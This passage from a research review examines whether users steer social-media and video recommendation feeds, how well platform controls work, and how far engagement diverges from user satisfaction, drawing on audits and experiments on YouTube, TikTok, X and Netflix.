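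The platform thus gains 4 from each listener in the first group and loses 12 from each in the second. It profits from adding the button only if the first group is more than three times as large as the second, and the second group most needed the help. A platform could have other reasons to add friction. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) models a trade-off between immediate revenue and long-term engagement and finds that more friction can increase engagement, though it leaves open when this would happen among competing apps.

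## Do real users steer their feeds, and do the controls work?

To steer a feed as Shirali describes, a user has to look ahead and send a signal without giving up too much, and the algorithm has to change its recommendations in response. Researchers have tested these conditions on real people and platforms, though rarely in the same study. There is fairly good evidence that many people try to steer. Their success depends on the platform, the button they press and what they watch afterwards.

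### An experiment with a music player

A platform's records can't show whether someone liked a song because she enjoyed it or because she wanted more songs like it. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, avoided this problem by building their own music player and varying only what they told people about its algorithm. They recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually.

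Each participant listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart them. At the start, the researchers told half the participants that the player would learn their tastes and recommend music at the end. They told the other half that they were studying what the general population likes, so this group had no recommendations to influence. Before the second session, some participants read that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, others read that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song, and the rest received no new information. The player actually chose songs at random in both sessions, so better recommendations couldn't explain any change in behaviour.

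In the second session, people who had read about likes and dislikes used them on an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for people who had read about listening time. That is about 1.8 times as many, although the paper's abstract gives the ratio as 1.9. The average for people who had learned nothing new was roughly halfway between the two.

Expecting recommendations also led people to like or dislike 3.6 more songs, skip 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds and click the player's other controls 6.9 more times. They spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening to tell the player more about their tastes, as a strategic user would. The increase in likes and dislikes was 4.7 songs among people who used music services more than once a week and 1.5 among everyone else, perhaps because frequent listeners care more about what they hear later.

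These results could partly reflect demand effects, in which participants do what they think the experimenter wants. For example, someone told that likes matter may press "like" to be cooperative. Cen and colleagues reply that people who had read about listening time used fewer likes and dislikes, though their instructions never mentioned either. They add that the promise of recommendations gave no hint about how to behave, and that each participant saw only one version of the study's purpose. People under 35 mostly responded to the promise by skipping more, while older people made more use of the other controls.

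The argument about the promise is more convincing than the one about listening time. Telling people that the algorithm tracks listening time implies that likes matter less, so a cooperative participant might well use fewer of them. Another result also doesn't fit the strategic explanation. If people used the information to get better recommendations, it should have affected those who expected recommendations more than those who didn't. It affected both groups about equally, which Cen and colleagues call surprising. They suggest that people may plan ahead out of habit after years of using services like Spotify. Habit would still make clicks a poor record of taste, but a person acting out of habit isn't weighing the current song against future ones.

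Participants in the experiment also needed little foresight. The reward was minutes away and a like took one click, whereas Shirali's working listener has to turn down songs she would enjoy. The extra skips come closest to that sacrifice. No one has tested whether any of this behaviour improved the recommendations people received.

### What people say they do

After the experiment, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them on real platforms. About 47% described doing so, 28% did not, and the rest gave unclear answers. One participant had given a thumbs-up to a song they hated in order to hear more punk. Others used private browsing or kept several accounts. The 47% is a rough figure, because the researchers used ChatGPT to classify the answers in ten runs and reported a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question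 also gave examples of strategic behaviour, which may have encouraged people to say yes.

The figure was higher in the TikTok survey that Haupt and colleagues used to design their model, where nearly 60% of respondents said they actively curated their feeds. The respondents were recruited through Amazon's crowd-work site Mechanical Turk. One was careful to finish even uninteresting videos in the right categories and to skip videos in the wrong ones. Minority users in the model use the same two tactics. Another respondent would click on a video twice and then search for its topic, but wasn't sure that this worked.

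People who do paid tasks online may be more aware of algorithms than most. Self-reports are also a poor measure of frequency, since someone who once liked a video for strategic reasons could honestly answer yes. In the interviews for *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?* (2021), most users said they "do nothing" about their recommendations. One knew how to turn off unwanted notifications but admitted being too lazy to do it. The surveys and interviews are compatible if many people steer occasionally and few do it persistently. However, the models require persistent steering when one refusal isn't enough.

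People who steer their feeds also have to guess how the algorithm works, and researchers call these guesses folk theories. Milton, Runningen and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling Entangled Feeds*, collected them in seven design workshops with 21 social media users who had anxiety, depression or post-traumatic stress disorder, in some cases self-diagnosed. Participants believed that platforms treat every click, comment and second of viewing as approval, even when the person hated the post. Some therefore hesitated to correct posts that stigmatised mental illness, for fear of getting more of them. The theory is too simple for a platform like X, which gives negative weight to blocks and reports, but it is a reasonable description of how angry comments are treated.

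Milton and colleagues call it "entanglement" when a user can't connect her actions with the changes in her feed and their effect on her feelings. Some participants wanted to reset a feed full of distressing posts and couldn't find a way. Others found several relevant buttons and had to guess which would help. Almost all of them said the buttons for showing disinterest didn't work, and one had blocked the same source about seven times. In *Filtering Discomforting Recommendations with Large Language Models* (2024), 12 of 15 interviewees were unhappy that they couldn't tell whether a platform had acted on their "Not Interested" feedback.

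The groups are small, and people with bad experiences may have been more likely to volunteer. Their impressions could also be wrong, since a feed can change without anyone noticing. But the models assume that a user knows how the algorithm will respond before she acts. If she can't see a response even afterwards, she has little reason to give up anything to get one, however patient she is.

### Do the buttons change the feed?

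The largest test of YouTube's controls found small effects. For the Mozilla Foundation study *Does This Button Work?*, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) collected data from 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to each suggested video. When a volunteer clicked it, the extension pressed one of YouTube's own buttons in the background, chosen at random for that person. DataEthics' *Investigation Shows That YouTube's User Controls Are Ineffective* reported that "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations. Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds* reported that the dislike button prevented 12% and "Not interested" 11%.

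*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) used automated accounts and reports very different results. In August 2022, 139 accounts each watched 40 videos on one of four political or anti-religious topics. Each then repeated a single tactic 40 times, pressing a button only when a suitable video appeared. The table shows the average change in the topic's share of the top ten homepage recommendations, beside the Mozilla figures.

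| Action | Change in topic's share (Liu and colleagues) | Unwanted videos prevented (Ricks and McCrosky) |
|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | −88% | 11% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | −49% | 43% |
| Dislike a video already watched | −45% | 12% |
| Delete videos from watch history | −77% | – |
| Watch neutral news instead | −38% | – |
| Do nothing | +32% | – |

The columns measure different things, and the users also behaved differently. An automated account used one tactic persistently and watched nothing more on the topic. Mozilla's volunteers, as Liu and colleagues point out, may have kept watching videos similar to the ones they rejected. So YouTube's algorithm could respond strongly to a consistent user and still give ordinary users recommendations they don't want.

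None of the tactics significantly changed the suggestions that appear beside a video while it plays. This isn't surprising, because the researchers always measured these suggestions beside a video on the unwanted topic. But it means that a user who watches one such video is shown similar ones again, even if she has cleared the topic from her homepage.

Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American adults and adjusted the results to represent YouTube's adult users in the United States. About 44% didn't know that "Not interested" existed. Among those who knew of it and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it. People who had used the buttons rated "Don't recommend channel" more effective than "Not interested" (4.1 against 3.4 out of 5), although the audit found the opposite. Blocking a channel almost always removed that channel, but other channels' videos on the same topic kept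 appearing. Users may find it easier to notice that a channel has disappeared than that a topic has become rarer.

TikTok relies more on viewing behaviour than on subscriptions. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, gave several TikTok accounts the same history. They recorded the data one account sent to TikTok and replayed it from new accounts, which could then behave differently. The original account searched for cooking videos, watched 25 of them, and kept watching every cooking video in its feed. Cooking made up 44.5% of its next 200 videos, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything.

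In a first test, cooking made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for accounts that skipped it and 4.75% for accounts that marked each cooking video "Not interested". The 4.75% share was statistically indistinguishable from the share in an unpersonalised feed.

These shares also give a rough idea of how much effort steering takes. An account using the button saw and marked only nine or ten cooking videos in 200, while an account that skipped them had to skip about 32. The button therefore took fewer actions and worked better, provided the user could find it. TikTok puts it in the "Share" menu or behind a long press on the video.

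The accounts that pressed the button also watched each cooking video first, and still got fewer of them. In Shirali's model, a button stops working if everyone who presses it watches the video first. The button may have worked in the audit because a handful of test accounts can't change what TikTok has learned from a billion users, or because TikTok designed it to override viewing behaviour. The audit's results fit both explanations.

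### Whether the change lasts

Kaplan and colleagues ran a longer experiment five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. The button beat skipping in 10 of the 15 runs and did about as well in the rest. After showing disinterest for 200 videos, some accounts began watching the topic again while matching accounts kept rejecting it. The researchers counted a relapse when the accounts that resumed watching received significantly more videos on the topic than the matching accounts.

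Relapses occurred in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and in 5 of 15 after "Not interested". After skipping, cooking returned in all five runs, fitness in four and sports betting in two. A quick return is useful to someone whose tastes have changed, but for someone with inconsistent preferences, a few evenings of giving in could undo many disciplined ones. Shirali's listener has an easier task, because her type stays fixed for the session and one refusal can be enough.

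The test accounts had a single interest, never developed a new one and rejected the unwanted topic every time. Kaplan and colleagues don't expect real users to get the same results, and they note that a measurable reduction can still fall short of what people want. Someone who wanted no cooking videos would still have seen nine or ten in 200, and might reasonably conclude that the button didn't work.

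Audits also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits three years later and found significant changes. Small changes in the simulated users' interests or actions also altered the results. Data obtained under European privacy law suggested that TikTok's recommender may ignore explicit actions in some audits. If so, those audits would underestimate what the controls do for real people. The 2022 YouTube figures are best read as evidence of what YouTube's algorithm did at the time.

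### Telling a feed what to show

Users can reject a video with a button, but they can't use it to explain why. Some newer controls let users describe what they want. TikTok offers keyword filters, and Bluesky, a smaller social network, lets people build their own feeds or subscribe to ones that others have written. Few people seem to use such options. Of the participants interviewed for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, 21 had marked posts "Not interested", while only three had chosen topics from a list of interests.

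Even if a feed follows instructions, users have to know what to ask for. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, tested this with 400 people, who each began by describing a feed they would like. A language model then interviewed about half of them on the feed's purpose, its topics and what makes a post good or bad. The others read advice to consider the same things and wrote a second description by themselves. For each description, a language model selected and ranked posts from a pool of up to 20,000 Bluesky posts. Participants rated the top 20 posts from each of their two feeds, shown side by side in random order.

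Of the people interviewed, 48% preferred the feed based on the interview, 29% preferred the one based on their first description, and 23% had no preference. They liked 56% of posts in the interview feed and disliked 22%, compared with 50% and 28% in the original. Written advice made no significant difference, with 33% preferring the second feed and 28% the first. The interviews helped most when people had left out something important. One participant had asked for news about "my community", and the interviewer learned that this meant north-east Ohio.

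These feeds had no engagement objective, so a platform's self-interest can't explain why 29% of people preferred the original. Some found the interview feed repetitive. Others had given so many requirements that few posts could meet them, and irrelevant posts filled the gaps. A Star Wars fan got fewer Star Wars posts after the interview than before. The study therefore casts doubt on the models' assumption that users know exactly how rewarding each kind of content is. Participants judged the feeds in a single sitting, so the study doesn't show whether they would have kept using them.

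Users could also steer their feeds by choosing broad values. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label posts from people's own X feeds for 19 basic values, such as caring and achievement. They then re-ranked each feed, weighting the values by whether its owner wanted more or less of them. In the first of two experiments, with 141 people, the weights came from a questionnaire. In the second, 250 people adjusted the weights themselves and watched the feed change.

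Participants could tell their value-based feed from X's usual one when both were unlabelled, although this became harder as they combined more values. Across 188 re-ranked feeds, the average correlation between the two orders was 0.06, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, so they agreed on which of two posts should come first about 53% of the time. This doesn't show that X's order was bad for users, because ranking by almost any new criterion might produce a similar difference. Participants' ability to recognise the feed they had chosen also doesn't show that it made them better off.

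A feed can drift after a user has said what she wants, and she may forget to correct it. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser extension that asks for corrections while people browse YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. The user types in what she wants to see more of or avoid. If it's unclear whether a video matches, Compass asks her. If she dislikes a video after watching several on the same subject, it may suggest avoiding that subject. In a ten-day trial, eight people used Compass and seven used a simpler version that adjusted the feed once for each new request. Users of the simpler version had to visit a separate page to refine their preferences or repeat the adjustment.

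Compass users refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, while the other group made one refinement in total. One person in that group forgot that the tool existed. Content that people had asked for made up 49.3% of Compass feeds and 58.7% of viewing time, compared with 20.3% and 21.0% in the other group. The groups didn't differ significantly on content that people wanted to avoid, but both versions hid such videos automatically, so the trial couldn't test whether hiding them works.

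The trial was small, and Barua and colleagues recruited participants through personal connections and word of mouth. Compass users rated their time as better spent, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The results suggest that people may fail to steer their feeds as much because they forget as because they are impatient, so a user who never opens a settings page could still value next week's feed highly.

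Compass mostly worked by imitating a strategic user. When fewer than 6% of recent videos matched something a person had asked for, it searched for suitable videos, then watched and liked them in a background tab. It did this about 21 times per participant, and also inserted 107 videos directly into the eight participants' feeds. Steering therefore took almost no effort, and even a myopic user could benefit. But the method depends on YouTube's algorithm treating the software's views as the user's own. If many people used such a tool, YouTube would be predicting what similar users want partly from videos that only software had played.

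## How far do engagement and satisfaction diverge on real platforms?

Steering a feed is worthwhile only if the feed would otherwise show people things they don't want. Researchers can't observe utility directly, so they use a substitute for it when they measure how far it diverges from engagement. Some ask people whether they want to see a post, which measures stated preference. Others ask whether people regret a session, or offer them a way to restrict their own use and see whether their behaviour changes. The size of the gap they find depends on the platform, the type of content and the substitute.

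### What Twitter's algorithm chose in 2023

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared what an engagement-based algorithm selects with what users say they want. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants read all the tweets in random order, rated the emotions in each tweet and the emotions they felt, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analysis.

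The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the chronological ones, measured in standard deviations of the ratings within the chronological feed. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
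| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with the chronological feed. Across all tweets, stated preference also favoured the algorithm, but by only 0.06. That is a poor result for a system with so much data about each user, since a chronological feed makes no attempt to pick good tweets. On political tweets, people preferred the chronological feed.

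In the survey by Milli and colleagues, the posts the algorithm chose made readers feel more of all four emotions, and anger rose the most. The researchers had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, because platforms test their algorithms for retention and contented users should be more likely to return. If executives do care mainly about retention, as Cunningham argues, that concern had not stopped the algorithm from choosing posts that made readers angrier.

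The researchers also built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that she most wanted to see. This feed was bound to do better on stated preference, but it also contained less anger, more happiness and less political hostility than the algorithm's feed. Hostility fell almost entirely because the feed left out attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on her opponents were about as common as in the algorithm's feed, and she saw fewer tweets from the other side. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without this loss of tweets from the other side. The pool was small, and the engagement algorithm had chosen about half of it, so it may have contained few civil tweets from opponents.

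The audit measured stated preferences and emotions at a single moment, not regret or longer-term benefit. Some people may enjoy hostile tweets but be unwilling to admit it, although participants' reports of feeling angrier make this less likely to explain the whole result. Participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

### Later evidence from X

An audit of news later in 2023 had results more favourable to the algorithmic feed. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, tracked 243 people on X for three weeks. After a week of normal use, each person spent one week with only the algorithmic feed and one with only the chronological feed, in random order. The algorithmic feed contained less news, but its news sources were less extreme, less aligned with the reader's politics and slightly more reliable. This is consistent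 with the earlier audit, because a feed can link to moderate newspapers and still be full of angry political posts without links.

Switching feeds changed what people did on X but had little effect on their opinions of the platform. The surveys measured perceptions, so they don't show which feed was better for people, but they suggest that a platform can't rely on users to notice when their feed changes.

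In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values expressed in 715 American users' feeds with the values those users said they held. They collected posts from the feeds in September and October 2024 and used a language model to label the values each post expressed, such as caring or tradition. For each user, they then calculated the correlation between the ranking of values in the feed and the user's own ranking. A correlation of −1 would mean that one ranking was the reverse of the other.

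The accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But among the posts from those accounts, the algorithm tended to promote the ones that matched their values less well, with a correlation of −0.15. People's own actions may explain this.

| Correlation with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
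| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Posts the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |

People like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the actions in the study, yet code that Twitter released in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that maximum, replies would supply about two-thirds of the total score if every other action had the same weight as a like. Someone who argues with posts she dislikes would then be shown more of them.

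This account is plausible but untested. The data on individual actions came from 961 events by 149 people, and only about 65 of those events (6.8%) were replies. In a replication, the correlation between the algorithm's choices and users' values was again negative for Democrats (−0.20), but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04). Stated values are also a less direct measure of what users want to see than stated preferences about particular posts, since someone who values caring may still want to read about a war. Users underestimated the mismatch, and both groups on average believed the algorithm promoted values somewhat like their own.

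To find out whether a more engaging feed makes people better off, researchers have to assign feeds at random and follow users over time. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that did this with 4,965 American users for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among users who started on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations but had no significant effect on subjective wellbeing. Among those who started on the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological feed had no significant effect on either measure.

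Wellbeing is closer to utility than a rating of a single tweet is, but it is an insensitive measure. The order of posts in one app would have to matter a great deal to change how satisfied people were with their lives, and only about 1,200 participants had started with the chronological feed. The experiment makes a large benefit or harm less likely, but it can't rule out a small loss like the one Shirali's short-sighted listener accumulates.

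The algorithm also led some people to follow new political accounts, which they kept following after it was switched off. A chronological feed can therefore reflect the algorithm's past influence as well as people's own choices. If the algorithm had already influenced whom Twitter users followed, the audit by Milli and colleagues may understate the algorithm's effects.

### How much use comes from poor self-control

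None of these studies shows how much of their time on a platform people would rather have spent elsewhere. Allcott and colleagues estimated this in a 2020 experiment that, besides the payments for reducing use, tested a phone function for setting daily time limits on each app. Participants usually couldn't override a limit immediately, so someone who already used her phone as much as she wanted would have no reason to set one that stopped her. But people with access to the function used the apps substantially less.

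The economists fitted a model to the results of both treatments and used it to predict how much people would use social media if they had no self-control problems. They estimated that these problems cause 31% of use, or about 45 minutes a day for someone who spends two and a half hours a day on these apps. Of the measurements in this section, this estimate is the closest to utility as the two-system models define it, because it treats people's plans as the standard and infers those plans from their choices.

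Even if a third of use is unwanted, people may still benefit from the platform overall. In the earlier example with a moreishness of 0.5, one item in three was unwanted, but the user still got three-quarters of the utility she would have had from a feed with no moreishness.

The experiment also doesn't show that ranking by engagement causes the problem. It didn't vary the algorithm, and people can lose track of time because of notifications or boredom. Allcott and colleagues studied Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, so the estimate doesn't cover TikTok.

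Participants' own reports suggest that they benefited from using their phones less. According to Technology Decisions' *Digital addiction is real*, both the payments and the limits narrowed the gap between people's actual and ideal screen time. Participants also said they were less likely to lose sleep or use their phones to procrastinate. People who have just tried to cut down may be inclined to say it helped, but the limits also changed their behaviour.

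Other measures give a larger figure. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a paper on predicting which social media sessions people will regret, cites a finding by Reinecke and Hofmann that more than half of sessions conflict with other important goals. This figure is a share of sessions, whereas the 31% is a share of time. Conflict also differs from regret, since a student who watches videos for ten minutes when she should be revising may not regret it if she needed the break.

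Reducing engagement doesn't necessarily increase satisfaction. *Can't Stop* (Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues, 2026) studied 104 people who used short-video apps for a week. After 15 minutes of continuous scrolling, a participant's phone showed a pop-up suggesting a break, made the video gradually harder to see, or vibrated more and more strongly. Participants rated the interruptions on satisfaction, usefulness, sense of control, fit with their goals and resentment. The pop-up stopped people soonest, but their ratings of it fell quickly if they didn't stop at once. Ratings of the gradually obscured video held up better. A platform that chose the interruption that stopped scrolling fastest would still be using time as a proxy for satisfaction, but minimising it instead of maximising it.

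### Young adults and the news

People can also be dissatisfied with what they read, even if they spend a long time on it. For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) surveyed Americans aged 18 to 24 about the news they wanted and recorded what they engaged with in a mock social media feed. The researchers judged quality by NewsGuard's reliability ratings for news sources. Participants said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources, which they blamed on algorithms that put engagement first.

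The researchers then interviewed 20 people who showed such a gap. Each curated a news feed for an imaginary person, and on average these feeds were higher in quality than one designed to maximise engagement. Participants also rated them as more satisfying. They prioritised accuracy and diversity but kept some posts for being entertaining or relevant, so they weren't simply rejecting engaging content.

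The study measured stated preferences and behaviour in an artificial setting, and two features of its design probably exaggerate the benefit of curation. People may rate a feed more highly because they made it themselves. They were also choosing for someone else. The researchers intended this to reduce pressure to give respectable answers, but it is easy to recommend serious news to another person. The study did not test whether participants would have enjoyed reading these feeds every day.

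The interviews can't show how common the gap is, because the researchers excluded people without one. But only four of the 38 people who passed the other screening checks showed no gap, which suggests it was common among the people screened. A small group of paid survey-takers is still a weak basis for a general estimate.

### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

A platform may also increase engagement while trying to reduce it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses an experiment that one of China's largest short-video platforms ran in spring 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a randomly chosen tenth of users, the algorithm raised the ranking of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. until the user had received one.

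The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign week, 18.5% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the second. The first group's late-night use was 14.75% higher on average, and their total use was 2.18% higher. Eight weeks after the campaign, their late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to "forced exploration". Before the campaign, the algorithm rarely showed celebrity videos to some people who would have enjoyed them, so it had little evidence of their interest. The reminders exposed these people to celebrities, and the viewers' responses supplied that evidence. The algorithm then changed its recommendations, and the new feed held their attention for longer. The same thing happens in the model by Besbes and colleagues when a platform first shows a niche item to someone who likes it.

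Several results fit this explanation. The effect outlasted the campaign, and categories that users who were fans of celebrities also tended to watch, such as games and anime, gained a larger share of recommendations. Live-stream viewing, which the short-video algorithm doesn't control, did not change. This counts against the idea that the celebrities had simply made people fonder of the app.

The size of the effect is harder to explain. Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use rose by 93% among people who received a reminder because of the campaign. That is a large response to one clip of under 30 seconds in a feed of about 400 videos a day, and the measured changes in the feed were small. Celebrity entertainment, for instance, rose from 2.03% of recommendations to about 2.06%. The researchers think the algorithm also got better at choosing videos within each category, but they couldn't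 observe its internal updates. They expected recommendations to change most for people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates followed that pattern, but the differences between groups weren't statistically significant.

The experiment measured only behaviour, and Luo and colleagues leave open whether users were better or worse off. People might have stayed up because the videos suited them better or because the new feed was harder to leave. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the algorithm could have increased either span or moreishness, and viewing time doesn't show which. The late hour suggests that some people lost sleep, but Luo and colleagues didn't ask users about it.

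The result also shows why a reminder doesn't always work as that model predicts. A friendly message from a film star is itself tempting content, and a recommender can learn from how users respond to it.

### When engagement and satisfaction rise together

Netflix provides the best evidence that engagement and satisfaction can move in the same direction. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) analysed a 60-day experiment on 8.56 million subscribers in early 2025. One group kept the recommendation system as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix introduced. The table shows how much higher each outcome was for the second group.

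| Outcome per user | Difference |
|---|---|
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
| Different titles played | +1.2% |
| Titles watched for 30 minutes, or to the end if shorter | +1.3% |
| Titles given a thumbs-up | +0.57% |

People watched more and found more titles they liked. The gains were small, but they came from two months of routine engineering on a system Netflix had been improving for 20 years. The average title was about as good a match as before, though the share of titles that received a thumbs-up fell slightly, probably because people were trying some titles they would otherwise have skipped.

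A thumbs-up is a stated preference, but watching for 30 minutes is another form of engagement. Netflix also trains its system to increase thumbs-ups, among other signals, so they aren't an independent check on it. Nobody asked subscribers whether they regretted an evening's viewing. The experiment therefore shows that two signals of satisfaction rose along with viewing time, but not that people's lives improved.

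A second Netflix paper, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026), estimates how much viewing personalisation adds, using a model of choice fitted to data from two million American users. It estimates that engagement would fall by 4% if Netflix returned to the type of algorithm it used ten years earlier, by 12% if it recommended the most popular titles, and by 16% if it recommended titles at random.

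They also compared a typical user to whom Netflix recommends a title with an average user to whom it doesn't. The first user is more likely to watch the title. About 51% of the difference is because she was already more inclined to watch it, and another 42% is because a recommendation affects her more than it would most people. The remaining 7% is the effect that a recommendation would have on anyone.

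Netflix seems to match titles to individuals, because the last share would be much larger if people just watched whatever was on the screen. But an algorithm that had learned which shows each person couldn't stop watching would also produce a large effect. The paper measures only behaviour, and Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about what recommendations are worth to users.

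Netflix's reliance on subscriptions may help explain the contrast with Twitter. Its system treats plays and thumbs ratings as proxies for whether users will remain members. In Hébert and Zhong's model, a platform that charges money serves a user better than one that profits from her attention. The comparison is only suggestive, because films also differ from tweets. For example, a user can't reply angrily to a film and be shown more like it as a result. All the researchers on both Netflix papers worked for the company during the projects, one of them as a contractor on the second.

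Information from inside other platforms is less precise. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven content-ranking platforms agreed that many platforms already predict how users would answer a survey about each item and use these predictions in their rankings. The experts also agreed that this can improve retention. This suggests that platforms know engagement alone misses something that affects whether people come back, but not how much it misses. The European Commission examined TikTok's design because it "may stimulate behavioral addictions" (quoted by Meinhardt and colleagues), but this risk was suspected rather than measured.

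A platform may sometimes be able to narrow the gap without losing much engagement. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Piccardi and co-authors that moved posts expressing strong political hostility further down people's Twitter feeds. Users in the audit had often said they didn't want to see such posts. Moving them down did not reduce how often people liked and shared posts, but a platform funded by advertising would also want to know whether people spent less time on it.

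## Can a system infer what users want, and which of their wants should count?

To rank by anything other than engagement, a platform has to decide what it is trying to measure. The two-self models assume that system 2's judgement is the user's true preference, so a clip that only system 1 enjoyed counts as lost time. Not everyone accepts this standard, and those who do still have to explain how a platform could learn system 2's judgement from behaviour that system 1 helped to produce.

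### The case for the reflective self

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2023) describes an imaginary pantry that restocks itself based on what its owner eats. She finds tortilla chips hard to resist, so she keeps only a few small bags in the house. As she empties them, the pantry orders bigger ones, which is the same mistake the party host made with the crisps.

The owner worked out her compromise knowing both how good the chips taste and how she feels after a large bag. Her cravings reflected only the taste. The main reason to give her considered judgement more authority is that it draws on more of what matters to her. Following it doesn't mean giving up pleasure, because her plan included chips.

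Kleinberg and Mullainathan also describe an audit of Facebook by Agan and co-authors. Facebook's feed ranked posts lower if they came from friends of a different race (in the United States) or religion (in India), even after the researchers allowed for how much the user cared about the content. In a survey, the same users valued both groups' posts about equally. They may have given the answers they thought respectable, but Facebook's tool for suggesting new friends, where users choose more deliberately, didn't show the pattern, and time pressure made the bias worse in a laboratory version. A user who would be dismayed to learn that she scrolls past her friends in this way has good reason to want a feed that follows her considered view.

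### Objections to the reflective self

People can enjoy what they choose on impulse. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, give the example of a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The parent may be right about the child's welfare, but the child isn't making a mistake, because chocolate does taste good. An adult who enjoyed an evening of silly clips could likewise say that watching them wasn't a mistake.

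Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge that automatic responses are sometimes better than deliberate ones when people have had plenty of practice in a predictable setting. A viewer who has skipped thousands of videos may be able to tell within a second that a lecture is padded, even if she would say in a survey that she wants more lectures.

Stated preferences can be aspirations, too. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) recall that one of them ordered the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. The wish to see it was genuine, because the same person later watched it on a 15-hour flight. But if the service had responded to the order by sending more long biographical films, they would probably have been returned unwatched too.

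Infante and colleagues criticise preference purification, a method in which economists treat a person's inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what she would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly. Many economists use it. Infante and colleagues argue that it pictures a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Economists describe the shell's biases in detail, but they assume the inner agent is rational and give no psychological account of that rationality.

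Their examples show why the inner agent might be hard to find. In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference seems irrational, but nothing in the data shows which price is mistaken. In another experiment, workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. They picked unhealthy snacks more often when choosing in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungry, than when choosing after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same.

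The snack experiment is hard to explain with the two-self models because both groups were planning a week ahead, not choosing something to eat immediately. Both choices therefore seem to come from system 2, yet they differ. Asking people how happy they are may not help, since their answers also depend on what they are thinking about at the time.

### Replies to the objections

Some mistakes are uncontroversial. Infante and colleagues accept that a household makes a mistake when confusing tariffs lead it to pay more than it needs to for the same electricity. A user who sits through four confusing tutorials instead of one clear one makes a similar mistake. Choosing between a lecture and a comedy is more like choosing between an apple and a chocolate bar, where neither option is objectively better.

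Others think purification can be defended without assuming that a perfect reasoner sits inside each person. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which philosophers usually take to mean that her attitudes fit together. It argues that the structural notion is enough to explain what purification is for. This answers the objection that purification relies on bad psychology, but if a person's attitudes could fit together in several ways, someone still has to choose among them.

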